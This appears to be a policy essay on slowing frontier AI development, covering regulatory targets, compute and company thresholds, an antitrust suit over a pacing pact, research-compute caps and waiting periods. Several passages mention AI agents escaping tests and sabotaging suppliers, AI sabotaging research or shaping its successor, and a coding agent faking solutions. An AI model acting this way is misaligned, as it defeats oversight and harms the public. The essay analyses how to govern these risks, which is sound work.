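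Dhamani's objection shows that "taking over the internet" is too vague to restrict. A policy could restrict a narrower harm, in which agents escape from a company's test, rent servers, and sabotage a widely used software supplier's updates, so that hospitals lose their computers for days. The AI company, the cloud provider and the supplier could each prevent this. Isolated tests and checks on cloud customers are the obvious remedies, and the case for pacing depends on whether models are improving faster than these defences.

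The takeover forecast has the least evidence for its final steps, but it gives the most direct reason to limit speed. The danger grows inside the company as AI does more of the research and people check less of it. A regulator could limit unchecked AI research without knowing how a takeover would end, for example by requiring people to review a minimum share of the work. Staff could test whether the limit is needed by planting sabotage in a model's research and seeing how often the reviewers catch it.

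## Who would be restrained, and by whom

Most proposals to slow AI would restrain the companies that develop frontier models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counted only five to ten of them in the United States. Having so few companies to regulate makes enforcement easier, but other parties can prevent some harms that developers cannot.

| Party | Harms it can prevent | Harms it cannot prevent |
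| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Break-outs during tests; misuse through their own services; theft from their servers | Misuse of a model that someone else has published |
| Deployers (organisations that put a model to use) | Careless use, such as acting on a model's advice without checking it | Faults that arose in training |
| Cloud and data-centre owners | Criminals or runaway agents renting large amounts of compute | Harm from models that people run on their own machines |
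| Chip makers | Large training runs by buyers they refuse to supply | Anything people do with chips already sold |
| Individual researchers | Leaks, sabotage and reckless experiments of their own | Whatever a colleague is willing to do instead |
| States | Misuse by their own forces; harms by companies under their law | Harms by foreign companies and governments |

Much of the harm happens when someone uses a model, which is a reason to restrain deployers. But a business that buys access to a model can rarely detect a tendency to deceive that arose in training, and may itself be deceived. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that rules on use can cover far more activity than lawmakers intend. A Texas bill of 2025 would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect who gets a job. An employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on a social network, because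 the network's algorithm affects who sees the advertisement.

The problem with restricting chips is that it affects every use of AI at once. Restrictions on individual researchers would have to cover those at universities and start-ups as well as large companies, and a company can usually replace an employee who refuses to run an experiment.

States can compel everyone else on the list, at least within their borders, but that power is a danger too. The blogger thedavidsj argues in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that whoever controlled the world's supply of compute would necessarily have great power. This is a serious objection to worldwide control of chips, but a weaker one to a national law that covers a handful of companies and that courts can review.

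### Matching the restriction to the source of the harm

Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, proposes choosing among these targets by restricting the layer of AI development where the risk arises. He distinguishes four layers: computing infrastructure, research and development, the training of individual models, and deployment. The type of restriction then depends on how the harm increases. If harm jumps once AI passes some level, he favours a hard cap. If it grows smoothly, as unemployment might, he favours a tax, which lets the most valuable uses continue.

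The rule is useful for rejecting badly aimed proposals. A moratorium on new data centres would hold back ordinary uses of AI as much as the training of new models, and would also affect scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A flat tax on AI use would penalise a company for running an old, harmless model. It is less clear which policies the rule supports for particular harms.

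**Misuse of a released model.** Suppose a criminal uses a newly released model to write malware. Calero would restrict research and training, because he thinks catastrophic misuse depends more on how capable models are than on how widely people use them. That is a good reason not to tax all use. But the criminal also needs access to the model, and the developer can refuse risky customers and block risky requests without stopping its research. Restricting deployment is therefore the better way to address this harm, as long as the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers set by training) to itself. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so once a developer publishes them, it can no longer refuse anyone. The restriction then has to apply to the decision to publish.

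The attack on Hugging Face began as an accident in OpenAI's research and development, so Calero's rule correctly favors restrictions there over limits on release. The rule also suggests that limits on training would miss most of the activity, since he estimates, from one company's figures for one year, that final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute. But a cap on research compute would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI could have run the same badly isolated test within the cap. The restriction needed is a duty to isolate and monitor such tests, which the rule does not identify.

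**Theft of model weights** depends on how well a company guards what it has already made, so it doesn't fit any of the four layers. The responsible parties are the developer and any cloud company that stores the weights. Amodei's June proposal would require developers to meet strong security standards and hire testers who regularly try to break in.

A slowdown can increase the risk of theft, as Calero acknowledges. It keeps the same model near the frontier for longer, so thieves have more time to steal it while it is still valuable. If thieves had a 2% chance each month of stealing a given model (an invented figure), their chance would be 11% over six months and 22% over a year. Any law that slows development should therefore also set security standards.

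### Rules for models and rules for companies

Even a law aimed only at developers has to define which developers it covers. Lawmakers can base the definition on the model, usually on its training compute, or on the company itself.

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that training compute is appealing as a basis for regulation because it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to measure. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could use the size of a planned run to predict roughly how large an advance it will bring, but warns that this may stop working as developers find other ways to improve models.

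Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute has already become an unreliable measure of a model's capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training compute was probably well below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Models of this kind also do better when they have more time to work on a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

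Lawmakers would have to decide whether the count of training operations includes failed runs, or the compute used to generate artificial training data. A harder case is a covered model that invents a more efficient design, which the company then uses to train a new model below the threshold. One would expect recursive self-improvement to produce such cases. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years, so a growing number of dangerous models would fall below a fixed threshold as AI research sped up.

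Regulators can lower a threshold. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the one in the EU's AI Act, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The Center would prefer a definition based on dangerous capabilities. But such a definition gives developers a reason not to look for those capabilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, so it would work only if someone else did the testing.

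Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate the company instead. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current year. They compare this to banking, where products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. The company would report on all its work at regular intervals, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

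A company could try to avoid the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. If it spent $3 billion through four of them, each would spend $750 million and stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply convincingly that banking law already has tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious in so small an industry. Calero raises a harder problem for a slowdown, which is that limits on the largest companies let smaller ones catch up. This is a serious problem if the law holds the largest companies back, though a minor one if it only requires them to publish information.

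The two approaches differ most on unusual cases.

- **A small firm with a strong model.** Suppose a firm spends $200 million and trains a near-frontier model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Neither a $1 billion spending threshold nor a 10²⁶ compute threshold covers it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would miss dangerous models from behind the frontier if such models became common. They would consider adding a rule for any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, but advise caution because experts disagree about what counts.

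- **Weights that anyone can already download.** Either rule could stop a company from publishing its next model, but neither can recall copies of the last one. A government could restrict possession, though Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about personal liberty and doubt that this would work without close international cooperation. They would rather spend heavily on protecting essential services. Published weights also weaken restrictions on other models. If a tax on commercial models is high enough, Calero notes, customers will run downloadable ones instead.

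- **A model used only inside the company.** A compute threshold can cover it, provided that the duties begin before release. But some dangers come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Each might pass a safety test alone and still be dangerous when the company uses them together. A rule for the whole company can cover both.

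The company-based rule fits pacing better, since pacing is mainly about what happens inside a few large companies. Lawmakers could also cover any developer that crosses either threshold, which would include a company that trains a very large model on a modest budget but still wouldn't cover the small firm in the first example.

### Whether the leading company should set the pace

Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects to letting the leading AI company decide how fast the whole industry develops AI. He argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise any part that hindered it. He is in effect accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

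Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

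Developers' record on voluntary promises supports him. ARI, an advocacy group that wants a binding federal law, reports that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety commitments in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented this.

Karpf goes too far, however, when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Three months before the September plan, Amodei had called for binding regulation by an equivalent of the US Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block a model's deployment. He would limit that power to four kinds of risk and add protections against political favouritism.

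Karpf's stronger complaint is that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as a requirement that rivals adopt tests Anthropic already uses. A rule that helps Anthropic can also be good for the public, so the advantage is not enough reason to reject it, but it is a reason to look closely at how a slowdown would work. A cap on the compute each company can use for research would force the largest companies to stop growing and let the others catch up, while a limit on how fast each company's models can improve would keep the leader ahead. Lawmakers who worry about Anthropic's motives should be more suspicious of a limit on improvement.

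One compromise is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legal powers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry and draws on its expertise. An essay in Lawfare describes a version for AI that the executive branch is considering. All frontier developers would have to follow the organisation's rules. It would enforce them directly, and companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

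The essay argues that careful design can guard against capture. A supervising agency answers part of Karpf's objection, because no company could leave when the rules became inconvenient. But the largest two or three members could easily come to control an organisation with so few, so the risk of capture depends largely on who else has a vote.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Any AI company can slow down by itself, but it risks losing customers to rivals. Companies could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but that may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Price-fixing is the usual example, but an agreement to improve products more slowly could also count.

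Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government need not take part in talks between companies, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work.

Both may be right, because they may have been talking about different things. Companies that warn each other about a security flaw do little to restrain competition. A shared safety test is riskier, since it may delay a product. The second step of Amodei's plan, an agreed limit on the rate of progress, directly restrains what the companies compete over. Altman committed OpenAI only to the first step, embedded evaluators, which sets no limit on speed.

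On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports, and do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Musk posted "Dario is right" within about an hour of the essay. The plaintiffs also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had already confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind began several weeks earlier.

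*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes an unusual claim of injury, that subscribers pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them. Suppose, using invented prices, that a customer pays $20 a month for a subscription that would have cost $18 in a competitive market. The overcharge is $2 a month, and because the plaintiffs want triple damages, they would ask for $6. They concede that the effect has not yet appeared in any product, but argue that the agreement has already changed what the companies invest in and release. They also want the court to order an end to the agreement.

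The agreement is the weakest part of the case. Amodei and Altman both endorsed "pacing" but meant different things by it, and nobody has shown that the four companies accepted a particular speed. Musk's three words commit SpaceXAI to very little. Lehane's statement may be more damaging, because the lawsuit could force the companies to disclose what those weeks of joint work covered.

No court has ruled on any of this. By 3 October the four plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none of the companies had responded. The judge had not yet certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other subscribers. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is on 23 December.

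The suit could deter cooperation even if it fails. Felstead (2025) had already warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust risk might discourage joint safety work that clearly benefits the public. American companies also have little official guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained in May that regulators had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. The two federal antitrust agencies have asked for comments on new ones, and the institute wants these to cover AI safety.

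ICLE, a law and economics research centre, has suggested restoring a protection for companies whose combined market share is no more than 20%. That would probably not help the leading AI developers, whose combined share is surely larger. Its other proposal, which is more relevant, is for regulators to confirm that courts should weigh the benefits of open safety standards against any harm to competition, instead of treating the standards as automatically illegal.

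According to its *Antitrust* page, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked a panel of contributors whether current law already allows AI rivals to cooperate on safety or whether regulators should clarify the rules. Guidance could make it legally safer for companies to share test results and develop common standards, but it is unlikely to make them comfortable with jointly limiting the speed of AI development.

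The companies would probably need a law to slow down together. If Congress ordered each of them to slow down, they would not need an agreement with one another. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear behind proposals to slow AI. He warns in ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the most powerful technology companies control its safety.

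## Limits on computing power

A law that ordered each company to slow down would still have to specify what to limit. Leicht distinguishes three kinds of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources, chiefly compute, used to make models more capable. Safety gates require a developer to meet a safety standard before it can go further. Speed limits cap progress over a given period, for example at a certain gain each year on an index of capabilities. Leicht would combine all three in sequence.

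Input limits are the most popular because, according to Leicht, they are easy to measure and agree to. Even Zuckerberg, who opposes a coordinated slowdown, has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers. With an input limit, regulators also don't have to judge how dangerous a particular model is. But compute is only a proxy for capability, so the limit works only as long as less compute reliably means slower progress.

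### Caps on a single training run

The simplest input limit is a maximum size for a training run. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants to stop the training of general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" until people know how to build them safely. Critics of the 2023 letter complained that nobody knew what that phrase meant. PauseAI defines it as a system that meets any one of three conditions:

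- it has more than 10¹² parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act;
- people expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed the most detailed limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

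| Activity | Size | Rule in the draft treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Over 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Any smaller training run | Over 10²² operations | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, after seeing the code and data |
| Any training run | Under 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
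| Connecting AI chips | More capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The limit on connected chips reinforces the limits on training. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴, and 200 years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. These are minimum times, because chips rarely run at full speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

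The treaty's limits are so low that they would prohibit training runs a hundredth of the size at which California's law starts to apply. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models in mid-2025 whose training had already exceeded 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

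Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. PauseAI's third condition has the same problem. Since nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, Scher and colleagues chose a cautious compute limit that leaves a margin for better algorithms.

### Why a fixed number stops working

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the factor at about 3.5. At the lower rate, a regulator would have to reduce the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ operations to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three to keep covering the same capabilities. After a little over four years the threshold would reach 10²², and the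 ban would cover runs that at first needed no approval. The limit on connected chips would also have to shrink, until it covered ordinary computers.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations required by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods of training general-purpose models, methods of training across scattered chips, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think these are necessary. They are right that a cap on operations would not last long by itself. But restrictions on research are much harder to enforce than a ban on large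 clusters of chips, and researchers could still test many ideas in runs too small to need approval.

**Running a model for longer** is another way around a cap, because it can improve the model's answers without more training. Ord (2025) warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this could derail regulation based on training compute.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a MIRI fellowship project, checked this against benchmark results. On a set of difficult science questions, one group of models needed about 111,000 tokens (fragments of words) to reach a score of 70%. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes roughly 25 times the running compute, which is more than those two figures imply.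 The gains from running models longer level off, and models with more training scored higher however long they all ran.

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, is more pessimistic and argues that models below a threshold can match frontier capability if they run for longer. Whether they can seems to depend on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific coding, the larger model gained five times as much from each extra token, but on some easier tests the smaller one gained at least as much. A cap on training compute should therefore limit what models can do in AI research, which is long and difficult work, more than what they can do on simpler tasks. A regulator would still need a wide margin, because on some tests models that reason at length have matched ordinary models with ten times the training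 compute.

**Distillation** is harder to control. A developer runs a strong model for a long time, collects its best answers and trains another model on them. The new model can produce similar answers with less computation, and a count of its training operations leaves out the strong model's computation unless the rule includes it. A developer might repeat the process, training each new model on the previous one's best answers to get a better model of the same size. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that companies do this. But the cost of reaching a given score on one set of tests has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, so good training data is quickly becoming cheaper to produce.

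The treaty's inspectors could catch distillation in runs above 10²² operations, because they would see all the training data and could refuse any method not on an approved list. Nobody would check smaller runs, and today's frontier models would still be available to distill from.

The obvious remedy is to revise the threshold. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The technical body would also test models from approved runs to learn how much capability a small run now produces.

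A threshold that has to fall every year would need both countries' consent every year. A safer treaty would include a yearly reduction and let the council cancel it by agreement. A country could then no longer weaken the limit just by refusing to vote.

### Caps on the share of compute for research

A cap on training runs does not restrict most of a company's research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying only training runs also creates a "software overhang". Researchers would keep improving their algorithms while they waited for permission to train. China could steal those improvements during the wait, and capabilities could jump once training was allowed.

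The alternative is to limit how much of its compute a company uses for research that makes models more capable. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed two ways to do this.

The blunter option is a full temporary pause, in which companies use all their compute for external inference (running finished models for customers). This would be relatively simple to enforce, because any training would be a violation. But it would stop safety research that needs compute, so it would make poor use of a long delay. The AI Futures Project treats it as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

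The other option sets two minimums, such as 70% of compute for external inference and 25% for published safety research. At most 5% would remain for everything else, including capabilities research. The government would measure how quickly models were improving and adjust the minimums.

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a simpler rule, a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027. They illustrate the idea with a company that cuts its capabilities work to 20%. If that company had 100,000 equal chips, the change would look like this:

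| Use | Chips before | Chips after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64,000 | 19,000 |
| Serving customers, where the results also go into training | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Serving customers, other | 19,000 | 51,000 |
| Filters against misuse | 4,000 | 11,000 |
| Other research, including safety | 4,000 | 11,000 |
| Idle | 7,000 | 7,000 |

Capabilities work falls from 66,000 chips to 20,000, counting the customer data that goes into training. Of the 46,000 chips this frees, 32,000 go to customers and only 7,000 to safety and other research. The proposed 15% cap would require capabilities work to fall by another 5,000 chips. The company could not meet the August minimums if they applied to all its chips, because the minimums total 95% and 7% of its chips are idle. A regulator would have to apply them only to chips in use.

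These caps would apply whatever the risk turned out to be. IFP, a think tank, prefers that companies move compute and staff away from automated AI research only after that research crosses a danger threshold.

### How much time a cap would buy

Larsen and Dean expect recursive self-improvement to cause runaway AI progress, an "intelligence explosion", and roughly estimate that the 15% cap would delay it by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting policy. They say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal.

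A simple formula gives a sense of what such a cap would do. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The rate of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, by people and by AI, and *C* is research compute. Both matter because researchers cannot tell which of their ideas work without compute to test them. If the company in the example cut its capabilities work from 66,000 chips to 15,000 and its research labour stayed the same, software would improve at (15/66)^0.45, or about 51%, of the earlier rate. A cut of more than three quarters in compute would therefore only halve the speed. Work that would have taken a year would take two, which fits Larsen and Dean's estimate if the intelligence explosion was otherwise about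 a year away.

The true slowdown could be larger. Part of the capped compute runs the AI agents that do research, so labour would fall as well. Training a new model from scratch would also take longer with fewer chips, and the formula leaves that out.

But the slowdown could be temporary. If better models made the company's researchers about 3.4 times as productive, software would improve as fast as it did before the cap. Recursive self-improvement might produce such a gain. Any estimate of the delay therefore assumes that compute continues to limit research even when AI labour is plentiful.

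There is some evidence that limiting computing power would slow AI progress. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the figure below 50% after allowing for the extra compute that Anthropic would have given its researchers as they became more productive, and concludes that limits on research compute look more promising. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. But the paper tested part of its theory on only two families of models, both from before the recent surge in AI-assisted research.

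A percentage cap also weakens as a company grows. Once the company had 440,000 chips, a 15% cap would let it use 66,000 for capabilities research, as many as before the cap. If it doubled its chips every year, it would reach that size in a little over two years, and income from the extra customers might help pay for the new chips. A cap on the number of chips would not weaken with growth, but it would let smaller companies catch up with the largest. The year's delay also depends on every company near the frontier obeying the cap, since an uncapped rival could take the lead.

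A company can improve safety in ways other than delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. In Gan's model, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point.

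This is a problem for Larsen and Dean's example, where customers get most of the freed chips. But the regulator in Gan's model must meet a deadline for every new capability and limit what customers lose. Those conditions rule out a long delay, so the result is little evidence against one. The result does suggest that a cap should come with a minimum for safety research, as in the August proposal.

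### Where to draw the line between safety and capabilities

Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities compute if its use improves capabilities at all, even if the work also improves safety. This includes compute used for experiments to improve algorithms, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains with compute classed as safety compute.

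This broad definition makes it harder to disguise capabilities research as safety work, but it also restricts useful safety work. Suppose a company retrains its coding agent to stop cheating on difficult tasks. The new agent is safer and also more capable, because it now solves problems it used to fake solving. The retraining would probably count as capabilities research and compete for the same 15,000 chips as everything else under the cap, even though OpenAI needed this kind of repair after the Hugging Face attack.

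With a narrower definition, the company could count the retraining as safety research, along with much other work that also improved its models. Staff would have a strong incentive to describe a project as safety research if that were the only way to get chips for it.

The August proposal is designed to avoid this dispute. For projects in the 25%, auditors would check that the company had published all its code and results, with limited exceptions. They would not have to decide whether the work was really safety research. A company would have little to gain from passing off model improvements as safety research if its rivals could read how it made them, and outsiders could spot flagrant abuses.

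Rivals abroad could also read the published results, so any capability gain that got through would spread immediately. Some safety research, such as a reliable way around a model's filters, is also dangerous to publish. The exceptions would have to cover such work, so auditors would again have to judge individual projects.

### Whether companies could evade the cap

Leicht's immediate objection to input limits is that they "seem fairly easy to game". Larsen and Dean largely agree about the simplest form of their own proposal, in which companies log and classify their work and an auditor checks the result. They worry most about companies using compute outside the audited total or misclassifying capabilities research, and point out that this can happen without anyone lying.

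Lifland warns that a company could use another company's models for its own AI research. The supplier would record that work as serving customers. If a cap moved tens of thousands of chips to serving customers, every other developer could use those chips for research unless auditors also checked what the largest customers were doing.

Larsen and Dean reply that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21% for capabilities research. By Greenblatt's formula, its software would then improve about 16% faster than it would at 15%, which would shorten the delay but leave most of it intact. So the objection is serious if the cap relies on companies' own reports, but much less so if audits are as good as Larsen and Dean hope. Nobody has yet tried such audits on this scale.

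Lifland's broader reply is that other kinds of pacing have the same weakness. A company could ignore a required safeguard, or a ban on using its newest model for research, on any chips the auditors didn't know about. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (LessWrong, 2026), elifland and romeo judge a compute cap to be about as good as, or slightly better than, a required delay before companies may use new models for AI research. They would ideally have both, because a cap slows research immediately while the delay does more in the long run.

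## Waiting periods and safety tests before the next step

A compute cap limits how much research a company can do, while a waiting period limits how soon its newest model can help with that research. A safety gate holds a model back until its developer meets a stated standard, however long that takes. Amodei's November outline includes both a waiting period and a safety gate. The waiting period is easier to apply because it only requires counting days, but it ends on the same day whether the model turns out to be safe or dangerous.

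### How a waiting period works

Suppose a company finishes training a frontier model on 1 March under a 60-day rule.

1. The company may sell access to the model straight away, and its staff may test it for safety.
2. Until 30 April, its researchers must rely on older models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for future models.
3. After that, they may use the new model for this work too.

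In the passage that Lifland responds to, Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He presents it as a way to draw a line between routine uses of AI, such as making a company's chips do arithmetic more efficiently, and fully automated recursive self-improvement, which he thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous. The waiting period delays all the uses in between, so nobody has to decide which of them are acceptable.

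Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei considers this a small first step. The AI Futures Project suggests a much longer wait, with companies using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow research and postpone the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage that research or shape its successor to suit itself.

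If a developer sells access to a new model during the waiting period, its customers may include other AI developers. Amodei's proposed law would stop anyone, including these customers, from using the new model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic's own pledge covers only Anthropic's research, so a rival with access to the model could use it for this sooner than Anthropic's staff could.

### What counts as a new model

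Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often keep improving it after release. A waiting period therefore needs a rule for when it begins. Amodei's law would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's pledge applies to each model that "advances the frontier", so someone has to decide how large an advance must be to count.

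Which earlier model an update is compared with matters as much as the size of the advance. Suppose the rule requires a waiting period for any gain of at least five points on some test, and a company makes a series of updates worth three points each. If regulators compare each update with the one before, the company never has to wait. If they compare it with the last model that completed a waiting period, the second update is six points ahead and the rule applies.

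annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, uses the second comparison. In this design, a company sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, and the clock starts on that day. Until the wait is over, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing, a stricter rule than Amodei's. The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or when a model remembers earlier tasks. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

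Companies could continue training during the wait. annawang considered blocking training too, but thought companies would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and stockpile untried algorithms. That seems sensible, although a company could finish an even stronger model while testers were still examining the last one.

### How much time a waiting period buys

Two groups have estimated the delay with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland reports the effect on two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports the effect on superintelligence.

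| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

The delays are small because research continues with the best model that has completed its wait, and that model is only slightly behind. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If better models caused all of that increase and it built up steadily, a company limited to models *t* days old would work at roughly 2^(−*t*/365) of the speed it could otherwise reach. That is 97% for 14 days, 89% for 60 days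 and 59% for nine months.

The same wait has more effect as progress speeds up. If the speed of research doubled every two months instead of every year, a 60-day wait would roughly halve that speed. This helps explain why the modelled delay is longer for the later milestones.

Lifland's figures also depend on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, not only to significantly more capable models. If companies could make many small improvements without waiting, the delay would be shorter.

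The underlying forecast is also shaky. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed the model so that AI improves slowly at judging which research results are valuable, because that skill is hard to measure and so hard to train. This one change moved the forecast date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is several times the effect of any waiting period in the table. The estimated delay from a waiting period is the difference between two runs of the same model, so some errors will cancel, but the figures are best read as rough estimates.

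Even so, they fall far short of what Amodei says he wants. In his September essay, he hoped for an extra year or two before critical capabilities, and Gould and Bostock conclude that 60 to 90 days would not provide that. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher about the 14-day trial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. He assumes that no research happens during the waits, so by Gould and Bostock's reasoning even this figure is probably too high.

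Häggström also thinks Anthropic should adopt a long wait now, whatever its rivals do. Whether a company would do this is a fair test of how seriously it takes its own warnings, but a company that waits alone delays only its own models.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run gains even less time by this measure. Lifland estimates from his model that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because research continues during the six weeks, so the eventual training run can use better methods. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They can both be right, since a company can lose much of its lead by postponing a run while barely changing when dangerous models arrive.

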